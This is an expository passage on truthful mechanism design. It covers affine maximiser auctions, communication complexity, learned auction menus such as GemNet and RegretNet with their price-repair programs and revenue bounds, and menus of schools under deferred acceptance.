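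$$v_i(x_i) - \frac{\max_y C_i(y) - C_i(x)}{w_i} = \frac{\text{score}(x) - \max_y C_i(y)}{w_i} .$$

On the right-hand side, only the score depends on $x$. All bidders therefore rank the outcomes in the same order at their respective prices, even if their values conflict sharply. When several outcomes tie for best, Su and colleagues choose the one that comes first on a fixed list.

The auction in which Ben bids with a handicap is an affine maximiser. Every bidder has weight 1, and there is a bonus of $-4$ if Ben wins and 6 if nobody wins. Any reserve price can likewise be treated as a bonus for not selling.

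An affine maximiser can earn the most revenue of all truthful auctions for several items. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson noted in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) that nobody knew the revenue-maximising auction for two bidders and two items with independent uniform values. Okada and Mikami solved the case where every value is between $c$ and $c+1$ dollars and $c$ is at least $91/15$ (about 6.07) in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (2026). They checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

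Their auction deducts a third of a dollar from the score of any outcome that splits the items between the bidders, and adds a reserve price for the pair. Suppose $c = 10$ and Ben values the items at 10.60 and 10.30. Ann can buy the first for 10.93, the second for 10.63 or both for 20.90. If she values them at 10.90 and 10.20, she buys both. Under VCG, she would have bought only the first, for 10.60, and Ben would have bought the second for 10.20. The seller would have received 20.80, 10 cents less.

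The reserve is about 20.05 dollars when $c = 10$, and it raises average revenue by only a thousandth of a cent. But some reserve always increases it, however large $c$ is. For smaller $c$, Okada and Mikami prove that the same auction without the reserve is best for a seller who has to sell both items. Their result does not cover a seller who may keep them, for example when values are between 0 and 1 dollar.

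### What affine maximisers leave out

Roberts proved a theorem in 1979 that applies when there are at least three alternatives and players can have any real values for them. As *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) states it, every deterministic truthful mechanism that can produce every alternative is then an affine maximiser. Curry and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover ordinary auctions. Bidders in an auction don't care what the others get, and extra items never make a bundle worth less to them, which rules out many combinations of values.

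*Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) shows by example that limiting the size of the values is enough to allow other mechanisms. Two players have values between 0 and 1 for the alternatives $a$, $b$ and $c$. The rule normally subtracts 1.5 from the total for $a$ and picks the alternative with the highest total. But if the first player prefers $c$ to $b$ by at least 0.5 and the second prefers $b$ to $c$ by at least 0.5, it picks $c$. The rule is truthful with suitable payments, but no choice of weights and bonuses reproduces it.

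Even with one item, the best auction is often not an affine maximiser. In a deterministic affine maximiser for two bidders, Ann's price is constant up to some bid by Ben and then rises along a straight line. Suppose her value is uniform between 0 and 1 dollar, while Ben's is below $b$ with probability $b^2$. Myerson's price for Ann is then

$$\frac12 + \frac{3b}{4} - \frac{1}{4b}$$

once Ben bids more than about 58 cents, and this is a curve.

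The difference can be much larger when values are correlated. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) considers two bidders whose values always add up to the same amount. Suppose that amount is 10 dollars and each value is uniform between 0 and 10. If Ben bids 2, the seller can infer that Ann's value is 8 and charge her 8. If he bids 3, her price should be 7. Setting each bidder's price to the larger of $b$ and $10 - b$, where $b$ is the other's bid, extracts the winner's full value, which averages 7.50 dollars. The two bidders still can't both strictly want the item, because neither price is ever below the other's bid. But an affine maximiser can't use these prices, because its price for Ann can never fall when Ben's bid rises. A second-price auction with the same reserve for both bidders earns at most 5 dollars in this example.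 For other correlated distributions, Sun and colleagues prove that deterministic affine maximisers earn an arbitrarily small share of the optimal revenue.

They propose adding a charge to each bidder's payment that depends only on the other bids. In the example, the seller could run a second-price auction and charge Ann an extra $10 - 2b$ whenever Ben's bid $b$ is below 5. If Ann's value is 8 and Ben's is 2, she pays $2 + 6 = 8$. Like the earlier entry fee, this charge preserves truthfulness, but individual rationality now depends on the assumed correlation. If Ann's value were 1 when Ben's is 2, she would lose the auction and still owe 6 dollars.

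Dobzinski and Nisan (2010), in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, found truthful auctions outside the family even for a seller who wants only a high total value. Their *Triage auctions* sell identical items to two bidders, starting from VCG prices and changing them when a bidder's value for a single item is a very high or very low fraction of their value for all the items.

Suppose two copies of the disc are for sale and the thresholds are 80 and 20 per cent. Ann values one copy at 9 dollars and two at 10, while Ben values one at 2 and two at 11. Ann values one copy at 90 per cent of her value for two, so Ben's prices rise from the VCG level of 1 and 10 to 2.25 and 11.25. Ben values one copy at only 18 per cent of his value for two, so Ann's price for one copy falls from 9 to 8.80, while her price for two stays at 11. Ann buys one copy and Ben buys nothing. This outcome is feasible, though one copy is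 left over and the total value is 9 instead of a possible 11. With these thresholds, the auction always achieves at least 80 per cent of the best total value, and moving them towards 100 and 0 per cent brings the auction's total as close to the best as desired.

Dobzinski and Nisan describe these auctions only by their prices. This makes truthfulness obvious, but they still have to prove that the outcome is good and that the two bidders together never want more copies than there are. An affine maximiser needs no separate proof of feasibility, because it chooses one outcome for everybody by maximising a common score. Menus can also lead to feasible choices without a common score.

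### One bidder at a time

A seller can avoid the problem of simultaneous choices by approaching the bidders in a fixed order and removing whatever they buy. Each bidder's menu depends only on the choices of earlier bidders, so honesty is best, and nobody can choose an item that has already been sold. Ties need no coordination, because an indifferent bidder chooses before the seller draws up the next menu. School admissions use a version without prices, in which applicants choose in turn.

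The drawback is that an early bidder may take an item that a later one values more. If the seller offers the disc for 5 dollars and asks Ben first, Ben buys it, and Ann, who values it at 10, gets nothing.

The loss of revenue can be modest. Suppose two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 12 dollars. If the first declines, the best price for the second is 6, which earns 3 dollars on average. A price of $p$ for the first bidder therefore earns

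$$p \times \frac{12 - p}{12} + 3 \times \frac{p}{12},$$

which is highest at $p = 7.50$ and comes to about 4.69 dollars. This is more than the 4 dollars from a second-price auction without a reserve and 94 per cent of the 5 dollars from Myerson's auction.

With more items, the seller can use richer menus. In one mechanism from *Computing Simple Mechanisms* (2021), each arriving buyer sees which items remain and decides whether to pay an entry fee. If they pay, the seller draws a random price for each remaining item, and the buyer may buy at most one item.

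Sequential choice also works for feasible sets that don't arise from scarcity, as long as each player's menu contains only local outcomes compatible with the earlier choices. But some players may then have only one option. The canoe-hire firm sends out only full canoes, so if Ann takes a seat and Ben declines, Carla's menu contains only "a seat". To keep the mechanism individually rational, the firm might have to pay her to take it.

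### The cost of coordination

In all these auctions except those with entirely fixed prices, working out a bidder's menu requires information about the other bidders. Dobzinski's taxation complexity measures the amount of this information as the number of bits needed to specify one of the menus a bidder might face.

Describing a bidder's menu in a second-price auction takes 10 bits if bids are whole dollars from 0 to 1,023, because the menu is determined by one of 1,024 prices. If a seller approaches bidders in a fixed order with fixed prices for $m$ items, a menu depends only on which items are left, so $m$ bits are enough. VCG menus need far more. With two bidders, Ann's price for a bundle $S$ is $v_B(M) - v_B(M \setminus S)$, where $v_B$ is Ben's valuation and $M$ is the set of all items. Subtracting her price for everything outside a bundle $T$ from her price for all the items gives Ben's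 value for $T$. Her menu therefore determines Ben's entire valuation, which has more than a million numbers when there are 20 items.

The bidders cannot generally avoid this communication by exchanging only the information that matters for the final allocation. Dobzinski's proof is simplest when every bundle has a finite price. For each menu Ann might face, imagine a version of Ann who values every bundle at its price on that menu, and so makes no profit. Ann also sends a final bit saying whether she made a profit. Suppose two different menus, each with its own version of Ann, led to the same messages, including this bit. Every message depends only on the sender's valuation and the earlier messages, so the messages would stay the same if the two Anns swapped menus. But some bundle has different prices on the two menus, so one of the Anns would now make a profit and her final bit would change.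 The two menus must therefore lead to different messages.

There are therefore at least as many possible sequences of messages as menus, and the taxation complexity exceeds the number of bits exchanged by at most one. Dobzinski's full proof removes the extra bit and allows infinite prices. For mechanisms that are truthful for all valuations, the total communication then depends, up to polynomial factors, only on the numbers of items and bidders and on the communication needed to name a menu, find the price of a single bundle and settle ties.

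The result holds only if the set of possible valuations is rich enough. It fails for *gross substitutes*, where raising the price of one item never makes a bidder want less of the others. VCG still has an enormous number of menus in this case, but bidders can find the best allocation and their payments with a modest number of messages, without learning the full menus.

*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) shows that this escape depends on how truthfulness is defined in an auction with several rounds. The usual definition requires honesty to be a bidder's best strategy as long as the other bidders act on *some* possible valuation. A stricter definition requires it whatever the others do. For example, Ben might plan to respond generously to one opening message from Ann and harshly to another, in a way that no valuation would justify. Ann may then gain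 by acting as if she had a different valuation. In a direct mechanism the two definitions coincide, because all bidders report at once and cannot react to each other.

The next table compares the shares of the best total value that deterministic auctions can guarantee with polynomial communication. All entries except 0.63 and 1 omit constant factors. An XOS bidder has several lists of item values and values a bundle at its highest total on any list.

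| Valuations | Ignoring incentives | Best known truthful auction, usual definition | Upper limit, stricter definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | $1/\sqrt{m}$ | $(\log m)/m$ | $(\log m)/m$ |
| XOS | 0.63 | $\sqrt{(\log m)/m}$ | $((\log m)/m)^{1/5}$ |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | $((\log m)/m)^{1/7}$ |

Qiu proved the limits in the last column. The limit for general valuations matches what an existing auction achieves, so that case is settled under the stricter definition. Gross substitutes have a perfect solution under the looser definition, but under the stricter one the guaranteed share shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

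Much less is known under the usual definition. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* shows a gap for three bidders between a limit of 0.366 for truthful auctions and one half without incentives. The gap persists as long as the number of bidders grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025) found that it does not extend to larger auctions of the same kind in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*. With many bidders who each want one particular set of items, even a method that ignores incentives cannot guarantee more than about a third. Since this is below 0.366, the limit no longer proves that requiring truthfulness lowers what an auction can guarantee.

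Randomized auctions can do much better. For two bidders who value an extra item less the more they already have, Qiu's auction combines two simple methods and guarantees about 62 per cent of the best total value, under the stricter definition. The auction first gives away some items at random. For each remaining item, the bidder who reports the higher value gets the right to buy it at the lower reported value. Both bidders then choose freely from the items reserved for them, and their choices cannot conflict because no item is open to both. For many bidders with general valuations, nobody has yet proved that deterministic auctions that are truthful in the usual sense must do worse than methods that ignore incentives.

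## Learned menus for scarce goods: repairing choices that collide

TEDI cannot be used directly when there is only one copy of each good, because two buyers may choose the same one. GemNet, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns menus for several bidders in this setting, where bidders either have additive values or want only one item. Before GemNet, learned menus were for a single buyer. Affine maximisers can also sell scarce goods, but many truthful auctions are not affine maximisers.

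An auction is truthful if the bidders' menus are compatible and each bidder gets a best entry from a menu that does not depend on their own bid. Wang and colleagues start from this theorem, proved earlier, which they credit to Hammond. A neural network can satisfy the other conditions by design, so most of the work in GemNet goes into making the menus compatible.

### Why shrinking everyone's share fails

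If two bidders choose the same disc, the obvious repair is to give each a 50% chance of getting it. Suppose Ann values the disc at $10 and Ben values it at $9. Ann's price is $6. Ben's price is $8 if Ann reports a value below $12, and $10 otherwise.

If Ann is honest, both choose the disc. The seller tosses a coin and charges only the winner, so Ann's expected utility is $0.5 \times (10 - 6) = 2$. If she reports 12, Ben's price rises to 10 and he declines. Ann then gets the disc for certain at 6 dollars, for a utility of 4. Her lie didn't change her own menu, but it changed Ben's choice and so raised her chance of getting the disc.

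Scaling can fail even if nobody's menu depends on anyone's report. Suppose Ann values the disc at 10 dollars and can buy it for 7.50 or a half chance of it for 3, while Ben always takes the disc. Before scaling, the disc gives her the larger expected gain (2.50 against 2). But if she takes it, the shares add up to 2 and the seller halves them, which reduces her gain to 1.25. If she takes the half chance, the shares add up to 1.5 and the seller cuts them by a third, which reduces her gain to 1.33. She therefore does better by reporting a value of 8, because the menu then assigns her the half chance.

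When the download seller first tried to sell a single disc, the coin toss was truthful. Both buyers faced a fixed price and had only one thing to buy, so halving Ann's gain could not change which option she preferred. With richer menus, the seller has to prevent collisions by changing the prices before anyone chooses.

### Training with a penalty for overselling

GemNet has two neural networks for each bidder, and their only input is the other bidders' bids. For each menu entry, one network computes the bidder's probability of getting each item, and the other computes the price. A menu usually has 300 entries, or 1,000 if there are more than five items. One entry always gives the bidder nothing and charges nothing.

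As with single-buyer menus, training spreads each bidder's choice smoothly over the entries. It minimises

$$-\,\text{revenue} \;+\; \lambda \sum_j \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i \tilde{x}_{ij} - (1 - s)\Big),$$

averaged over sampled values. Here $\tilde{x}_{ij}$ is bidder $i$'s average share of item $j$ under the softened choice, $s$ is a small safety allowance, and $\lambda$ grows during training. The penalty is zero unless the total share of some item exceeds $1 - s$.

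Wang and colleagues save versions of the network during training, then pick the one with the highest revenue among those that oversell in at most 0.1 or 0.5 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Training for three bidders and two items takes about 15 minutes.

### Changing prices on a grid

The next stage removes the remaining collisions on a grid of possible values. With two bidders, two items and 100 grid values per item, each bidder has 10,000 grid types. Fixing Ben's bid at one of these types determines which menu Ann sees, and a single optimisation problem can then adjust that menu's prices.

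Suppose Ann's learned menu offers the disc for 5 dollars, the printed manual for 3 dollars and both together for 7 dollars. The table shows what these entries are worth to three of her possible types, and what happens if the price of buying both together rises to 9.10 dollars.

| Ann's values (disc, manual) | Disc at 5 | Manual at 3 | Both at 7 | Both at 9.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.90 |
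| 9, 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.90 |
| 8, 3.50 | 3 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 2.40 |

Ben's menu depends on Ann's report. Suppose he chooses the disc only if she reports the first type. At the original prices, she would then take both items, and the disc would be sold twice. Raising the price of the pair by 2.10 makes the manual alone her best entry by 10 cents.

The other two types face the same price list. The second still buys both items and pays $2.10 more, but the third switches to the disc alone and pays $2 less. The prices therefore have to work for all of Ann's grid types at once.

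In general, let $C(t)$ contain the entries that fit with Ben's choice when Ann reports type $t$. If entry $k$ offers the shares $x_k$ at price $p_k$, the problem is to find price changes $\Delta_k$ that minimise $\sum_k |\Delta_k|$ subject to

$$\max_{k \in C(t)} \big[\, t \cdot x_k - p_k - \Delta_k \,\big] \;\ge\; t \cdot x_l - p_l - \Delta_l + \delta$$

for every grid type $t$ and every entry $l$ outside $C(t)$. The margin $\delta$ is the lead that a compatible entry must have over an incompatible one. This is a *mixed-integer program*, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here a 0-or-1 variable for each compatible entry marks whether it is to be Ann's best choice at a given type.

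A solution always exists, because the seller can raise the price of every option except "nothing for 0 dollars" until Ann never buys, and receiving nothing cannot collide with anyone's choice.

Repricing Ann's menu is enough when there are two bidders, but with more, the method reprices the bidders' menus one after another. When it reaches Carla, it counts the final choices of the bidders before her and the original choices of those after her. If these choices alone oversell an item, she must take none of it, and the method deals with the rest of the excess when it reaches the later bidders.

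No collisions remain after the repair. If an item were still oversold at some grid point, adding up the bidders' shares in order would give a total that first exceeds the limit at some bidder, say Carla. But under her program, she either gets none of the item or gets a share that keeps the total so far within the limit, so her share can't have pushed the total over. Repricing a later bidder changes only that bidder's choice, so it can't undo this.

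The price changes don't give bidders a new way to manipulate the auction. The seller computes them all before receiving any bids, and Ann's menu uses the changes for the grid point nearest to the other bidders' bids.

### From the grid to every possible value

Actual bids usually fall between grid points. If neighbouring grid values are $\epsilon$ apart, every bid is within $\epsilon/2$ of a grid value for each item. The guarantee extends to all bids if the menus and the bidders' preferences cannot change much over that distance.

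Wang and colleagues limit how fast the networks' outputs can change. A function has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Let $L_a$ be the constant for the shares and $L_p$ the constant for the prices. When the bids move from a grid point to a nearby profile, three things affect Ann's comparison between two entries: her own values, the entries' shares and their prices. With $m$ items worth at most $v_{\max}$ each, one entry's lead over another can shrink by at most

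$$\epsilon \left( \frac{m}{2} + m\, v_{\max} L_a + L_p \right).$$

If compatible entries lead incompatible ones by this much at the grid point, they stay ahead at nearby points. The shares in the chosen entries can still change by at most $\epsilon L_a / 2$ for each of the $n$ bidders, so the allowance $s = n \epsilon L_a / 2$ covers the total change.

In the experiments, $L_a$ is often between 0.00001 and 0.0001. A share then changes by at most 0.0001, even if the other bids move across their whole range from 0 to 1 dollar. Each bidder effectively has a fixed list of bundles, and only the prices depend on the other bids.

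The published proof has a gap. It requires the best entry at every grid value to lead all other entries, including compatible ones, by the margin, so that nobody's choice changes near a grid point. No menu that leaves a bidder a real choice can satisfy this. If grid values are 1 cent apart, the required margin is at least 1 cent. When the disc costs 50 cents, a bidder who values it at 50 cents is indifferent between buying it and not buying it. When it costs 50.5 cents, the best entry leads by only half a cent at values of 50 and 51 cents. The programs that Wang and colleagues ran drop the margin at most grid values, which is presumably why their menus still offer choices, but the proof doesn't cover those menus.

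A weaker condition closes the gap. An entry is compatible if it fits with everything the other bidders might choose near the grid point, and the condition requires a lead only over incompatible entries. Ann can then switch between compatible entries without causing a collision, and pricing her out of everything is still a solution. The margin also needs the term $m/2$ shown above. Wang and colleagues use 1 instead, which is enough for two items but can be too small for additive bidders with three or more. The tested menus still need to be checked against the corrected condition.

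### Making the programs small enough to solve

The first version of the method was far too slow. For two bidders and two items, each program had an average of 548,866 0-or-1 variables, about 55 for each of Ann's 10,000 grid types. Wang and colleagues reduced the work in four steps:

| Step added | Programs | 0-or-1 variables per program | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 548,866 | 9,771 |
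| Skip menus that already fit | 3,527 | 548,866 | 9,771 |
| Keep most choices that already fit | 3,527 | 38,312 | 629 |
| Allow only price increases | 3,527 | 373 | 2.9 |
| Use fewer grid points where menus change slowly | 3,527 | 28 | 1.1 |

Solved one after another, the original programs would have taken about three years, and the final ones take about an hour.

Typically, more than 99 per cent of the learned entries are worth less to a bidder than their price. If prices can only rise, these entries remain unattractive and the program can ignore them. In a test with three bidders and two items, allowing price cuts as well raised revenue only from 5.021 to 5.027.

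All four steps rely on starting from menus that almost fit together. Without training, one program would have to choose the shares and prices for all the bidders at once. Wang and colleagues discuss this option but expect it to be too slow to be practical.

### Revenue compared with other auctions

The next table gives average revenues when values are uniform between 0 and 1 dollar. The affine maximisers come from AMenuNet, a neural network that designs such auctions. "Separately" means running Myerson's optimal auction for each item.

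| Setting | GemNet | Affine maximiser | Separately | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.878 | 0.863 | 0.833 | 0.908 |
| 2 bidders, 5 items | 2.310 | 2.277 | 2.083 | 2.437 |
| 3 bidders, 3 items | 1.675 | 1.632 | 1.592 | 1.681 |
| 3 bidders, 5 items | 3.124 | 2.801 | 2.657 | 2.651 |
| 2 bidders who each want one of 10 items | 1.429 | 1.291 | – | 1.432 |

GemNet earns more than the affine maximisers in every row, usually by 1 to 3 per cent. With three bidders and three items, the learned affine maximiser sometimes gives a bidder an item they value at zero, although both rivals value it at 20 cents.

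The result for three bidders and five items is 18 per cent above selling the items separately, compared with 11 per cent for two bidders and five items. This is surprisingly high, because more competition would normally leave less to gain from bundling, so the result deserves an independent check.

Yao's 2017 solution, which covers two items and any number of bidders whose values can only be low or high, provides a firmer test. GemNet matched the optimal revenue in six of seven settings and came within 0.001 in the seventh, while the affine maximisers fell short of the optimum in all seven. Because each item has only two possible values, the gap in the proof about values between grid points doesn't matter here.

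In one of these settings, two bidders value each of two items at 3 dollars with probability 0.3 and at 7 otherwise. The optimal auction never sells an item for less than 7 dollars. At least one bidder values a given item at 7 with probability $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$, so the expected revenue is $2 \times 0.91 \times 7 = 12.74$. After training, GemNet gave the items to the right bidders but earned only 12.71. The price changes then raised its revenue to 12.74, so repairing menus does not always reduce revenue. A linear program can also solve these small cases.

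### RegretNet and approximate truthfulness

RegretNet takes the opposite approach. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this family of methods as one in which a network, often built so that the shares always fit together, computes the allocation, and another usually computes the payments. This design makes feasibility exact, but the networks have to learn truthfulness.

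The training penalises *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by lying:

$$\text{regret}_i(v) = \max_{r_i}\; u_i(r_i, v_{-i};\, v_i) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i};\, v_i).$$

Here $u_i(r_i, v_{-i}; v_i)$ is the utility of a bidder with true values $v_i$ who reports $r_i$. For two bidders and two items, the average measured regret was 0.0005 dollars, which could still mean that one bidder in a hundred can gain 5 cents by lying. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* that the regret a computer finds by searching for the best lie can never exceed the true regret. It may be lower if the search misses a better lie.

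A small regret can accompany a large increase in reported revenue. In the earlier example, a chance $x$ of a good costs $x^2/2$, so a buyer with a value of 0.50 does best with a half chance, which costs 0.125. If the mechanism instead gives an honest buyer a 53 per cent chance for 0.140, the buyer loses less than a twentieth of a cent, but the seller collects 12 per cent more. The buyer could avoid the extra payment by lying about their value.

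One of Wang and colleagues' tests, with a single item and three bidders whose values follow an irregular distribution, shows such an excess directly. The highest possible revenue under Myerson's theory is 2.368. RegretNet's reported revenue was 2.531, more than any truthful auction can earn. GemNet earned 2.346, about 1 per cent below the optimum.

Kong and colleagues study how such networks work after training by breaking down the internal activity of CITransNet, a later auction network, into 512 features. They find 165 whose strength steadily changes an outcome such as revenue or a bidder's utility. Strengthening 26 of these increased the regret found by search, and strengthening 17 reduced it. This analysis could help an auditor find the source of an incentive problem, but it doesn't make the auction truthful.

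### How close GemNet is to the best truthful auction

For two additive bidders and two items with values uniform between 0 and 1, the revenue of any truthful auction is a lower bound on the optimal revenue. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) calculate an upper bound in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*.

Truthfulness is a list of inequalities, each stating that one type cannot gain by posing as another. Jiang and colleagues give each inequality a non-negative weight and add the weighted inequalities to the revenue. For a truthful auction, this can only increase the total. If the weights leaving each type balance those arriving, plus the type's probability, the payments cancel and revenue is at most the average of

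$$\sum_j \max\big(0,\ \max_i \Phi_{ij}(v)\big), \qquad \Phi_{ij}(v) = v_{ij} - \frac{1}{f(v)} \sum_{v'_i} \lambda_i(v'_i, v_i)\,(v'_{ij} - v_{ij}).$$

Here $f(v)$ is the probability of the values $v$, and $\lambda_i(v'_i, v_i)$ is the weight on the inequality that stops type $v'_i$ from posing as $v_i$. This weight may depend on the other bidders' values. $\Phi_{ij}$ is the analogue of Myerson's virtual value, so the bound is what the seller would earn by giving each item to the bidder with the highest virtual value.

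A neural network searches for weights that make this bound low. Its design guarantees that the weights balance, so the bound holds even if training is poor, though it may then be loose. The bound is calculated on a grid, and for uniform distributions Jiang and colleagues prove a correction that extends it to all values. For one buyer and two goods with uniformly distributed values, they obtain a bound of 0.552, compared with an optimum of 0.549.

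For two bidders and two items, the upper bound on revenue is 0.892. Jiang and colleagues put GemNet's revenue at 0.876, within 1.8 per cent of the bound. The bound fell from 0.944 to 0.892 as the grid grew from 10 to 50 values per item, so a finer grid might narrow the gap further. RegretNet's revenue of 0.908 is above the bound. The text of the 2024 paper also gives a figure for GemNet that is above the bound, 0.8979, but this figure is not in the paper's table.

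For three bidders and two items, GemNet earns 1.079 and the bound is 1.120. RegretNet's 1.111 lies between them, so we cannot tell from the bound whether a truthful auction could earn as much.

### The cost of the grid

Halving the distance between grid values doubles the number of values for every item and every bidder. This multiplies the number of combinations by $2^4 = 16$ with two bidders and two items, and by $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ with three bidders and five items.

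A coarser grid takes less computation but needs larger margins, which can reduce revenue. Suppose two bidders compete for one disc, with values uniform between 0 and 1 dollar and a reserve price of 50 cents. If Ann's price must be 1 cent above Ben's bid whenever he bids more than 50 cents, the disc sometimes goes unsold even though she would have paid his bid. The seller loses 0.6 per cent of the optimal revenue. With a margin of 5 cents, the loss is 3 per cent.

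Wang and colleagues describe GemNet as scaling up to 8 bidders and 10 items, but the two numbers come from separate tests. The test with eight bidders had two items, each with only two possible values. The test with ten items had two bidders, each of whom wanted only one item. The largest test with additive bidders and continuous values had three bidders and five items.

Goods whose values do not simply add up, such as a pair of shoes, are harder still. Wang and colleagues (2025) explain how to give each bidder a BundleFlow menu that depends on the other bids, and how to penalise overselling during training as in GemNet. The obstacle is the price repair, which they leave to future work. A general valuation of ten items has 1,023 numbers, one for each bundle, so even two grid values per number would give $2^{1023}$ types for a single bidder.

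For a single item, Guo and colleagues avoid the grid. Their neural network picks one winner, so only its truthfulness may need repair. They use integer programs to search all possible bids for the reversals described earlier, in which a winner would lose by bidding more. This search is feasible only because the network is very small.

If reversals remain, the seller repairs the price after the bids arrive. Holding the other bids fixed, the programs find the highest bid at which the provisional winner would still lose, and this becomes the winner's minimum price. If the provisional winner bid less than that, the item stays unsold. The minimum price depends only on the other bids, so bidding honestly is optimal.

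Guo and colleagues also use this repair to make a version of RegretNet exactly truthful. They discard the learned payments and calculate the correct ones from the repaired allocation. This version was the best competing method in the two-bidder tests mentioned earlier, where it fell 2.7 per cent short of the upper bound, compared with 4.2 per cent for a second-price auction with the best reserve. With five bidders, the second-price auction did better, falling 2.4 per cent short compared with 2.8 per cent for this version of RegretNet. Guo and colleagues' own network fell 0.87 per cent short.

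## School places without prices: menus of available schools

A school district cannot use prices to decide who gets the last place at a popular school. It can still give each student a menu, which here is only a list of the schools the student could get by submitting some ranking. Hammond's general theorem still applies because its proof does not involve money. By this theorem, a rule is truthful exactly when an honest ranking always gets each student their favourite school on the menu.

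*Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2023) adds a test for whether a list of schools is a student's menu. Suppose a rule produces a list without using Ann's ranking, then gives her the school on the list that she ranks highest. That list is her menu, because she can get any school on it by ranking that school first, and cannot get any other school.

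In a simple example, three schools have one place each. The district gives each school a priority order over the students, based for instance on where they live.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's ranking | Hill | Lake | Park |
| Ben's ranking | Hill | Lake | Park |
| Carla's ranking | Lake | Hill | Park |
| Hill's priorities | Carla | Ann | Ben |
| Lake's priorities | Ben | Ann | Carla |
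| Park's priorities | Ann | Ben | Carla |

The *Boston mechanism*, which Boston and other cities used, fails the menu condition. All students apply to their first choice, and each school permanently accepts the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected students apply to their next choice, which may already be full. Here Hill accepts Ann, Lake accepts Carla, and Ben ends up at Park. If Ben had ranked Lake first, he would have got it ahead of Carla. Lake is therefore on his menu, and he prefers it to Park, but he gets Park when he ranks the schools honestly.

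### Choosing in turn

Under *serial dictatorship*, students choose in a fixed order. If Ann goes first, her menu contains all three schools, and she takes Hill. Ben's menu is then Lake and Park, and he takes Lake. Carla's menu contains only Park. The rule uses each student's ranking only to choose from the schools that are left, so no student can gain by misreporting it.

Only 6 of the 27 ways to assign three students to three schools put one student in each school, so the outcome space is not a product space. The result is feasible because the students choose in order, as bidders do when a seller approaches them one at a time with posted prices.

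But serial dictatorship does not use the schools' priorities. Carla ends up at Park although she prefers Hill and has the highest priority there. Economists say that a student has *justified envy* if a school she prefers to her own has admitted someone with lower priority there.

### The menu in deferred acceptance

*Deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, avoids justified envy. Students first apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally accepts the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. The process ends when no school rejects anyone.

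In the example, Ann and Ben apply to Hill and Carla applies to Lake. Hill holds Ann and rejects Ben, who applies to Lake and displaces Carla. Carla then applies to Hill and displaces Ann. Ann applies to Lake, is rejected, and goes to Park. Ben ends up at Lake and Carla at Hill. This matching is *stable*, meaning that no student has justified envy or prefers a school with a free place to their own.

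Ann's own application to Hill started the chain of rejections that pushed her out of it, but her menu shows that she could not have done better by ranking the schools dishonestly. To find the menu, Gonczarowski and colleagues remove Ann and let the schools make the offers. Each school offers its places in order of priority, and each student holds the best offer so far and rejects the others. When the offers stop, Ann's menu contains every school that has a free place or a place held by a student with lower priority than Ann.

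| Student removed | Places of the other two | Student's menu | Favourite on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben at Lake, Carla at Hill | Park | Park |
| Ben | Ann at Lake, Carla at Hill | Lake, Park | Lake |
| Carla | Ann at Hill, Ben at Lake | Hill, Park | Hill |

To see why this works, suppose Ann stays but rejects every offer. The other students end up in the same places as if she had left. Each school works down its priority order, so the schools that make Ann an offer are exactly those that finish with a free place or with a student who has lower priority than Ann. This list does not depend on her ranking of schools.

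We still have to show that ordinary deferred acceptance, where students apply, gives Ann her favourite school on the list. By the *rural hospitals theorem*, the same students get a place in every stable matching, including the one that the school-proposing version produces. Let $h$ be the school that Ann gets when students apply.

- School $h$ is on the list. If Ann had ranked only $h$, the same matching would still be stable. By the theorem, she would also get a place when schools make the offers, and it could only be at $h$. So $h$ makes her an offer, and until then she has rejected everything.
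- No school that Ann prefers to $h$ is on the list. If she had ranked only those schools, all of them would still have rejected her and she would have no place. By the theorem, she would have no place when schools make the offers either. But a student gives up an acceptable offer only for a better one, so none of those schools can have made her an offer.

By the earlier test, the list is Ann's menu. The argument also proves that deferred acceptance is truthful for students. Dubins and Freedman first published this result in 1981, and Roth published it in 1982.

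This method works only if the schools make the offers. If students applied while Ann was absent, Ben would get Hill and Carla would get Lake. Both schools would then wrongly seem open to Ann, because she has higher priority than Ben at Hill and higher priority than Carla at Lake. Her application to Hill would start the chain of rejections described above, and an application to Lake would start a similar one. When schools make the offers, Carla is already at Hill and Ben at Lake, so no such chain can start.

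A menu also differs from the list of schools where a student's priority turned out to be high enough. Park is on Ben's menu even though Ann, who has higher priority there, gets the place. If Ben had ranked Park first, Ann would have got Hill, leaving Park for Ben.

Competition can make menus very short. Suppose there are 1,000 schools with one place each, 1,001 students, and random rankings and priorities. Gonczarowski and colleagues calculate that a student's menu then contains at most 7.5 schools on average, and that she gets, on average, no better than about her 118th choice. With one fewer student, she would get roughly her seventh choice on average.

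### Why no school takes too many students

Park has only one place but appears on all three menus. The students' choices still fit together because deferred acceptance produces a single matching that respects every school's capacity and gives each student their favourite school on their own menu. Students rank the schools strictly, so each has only one favourite, and their separate choices reproduce that matching. In a VCG auction, a single allocation likewise gives every bidder a best bundle.

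The other students' menus also adjust together when one student's report changes. If Ben ranks Park first, his menu is still Lake and Park, and he gets Park. Ann's menu grows from Park alone to all three schools, and she takes Hill. Carla's menu becomes Hill and Lake, and she takes Lake.

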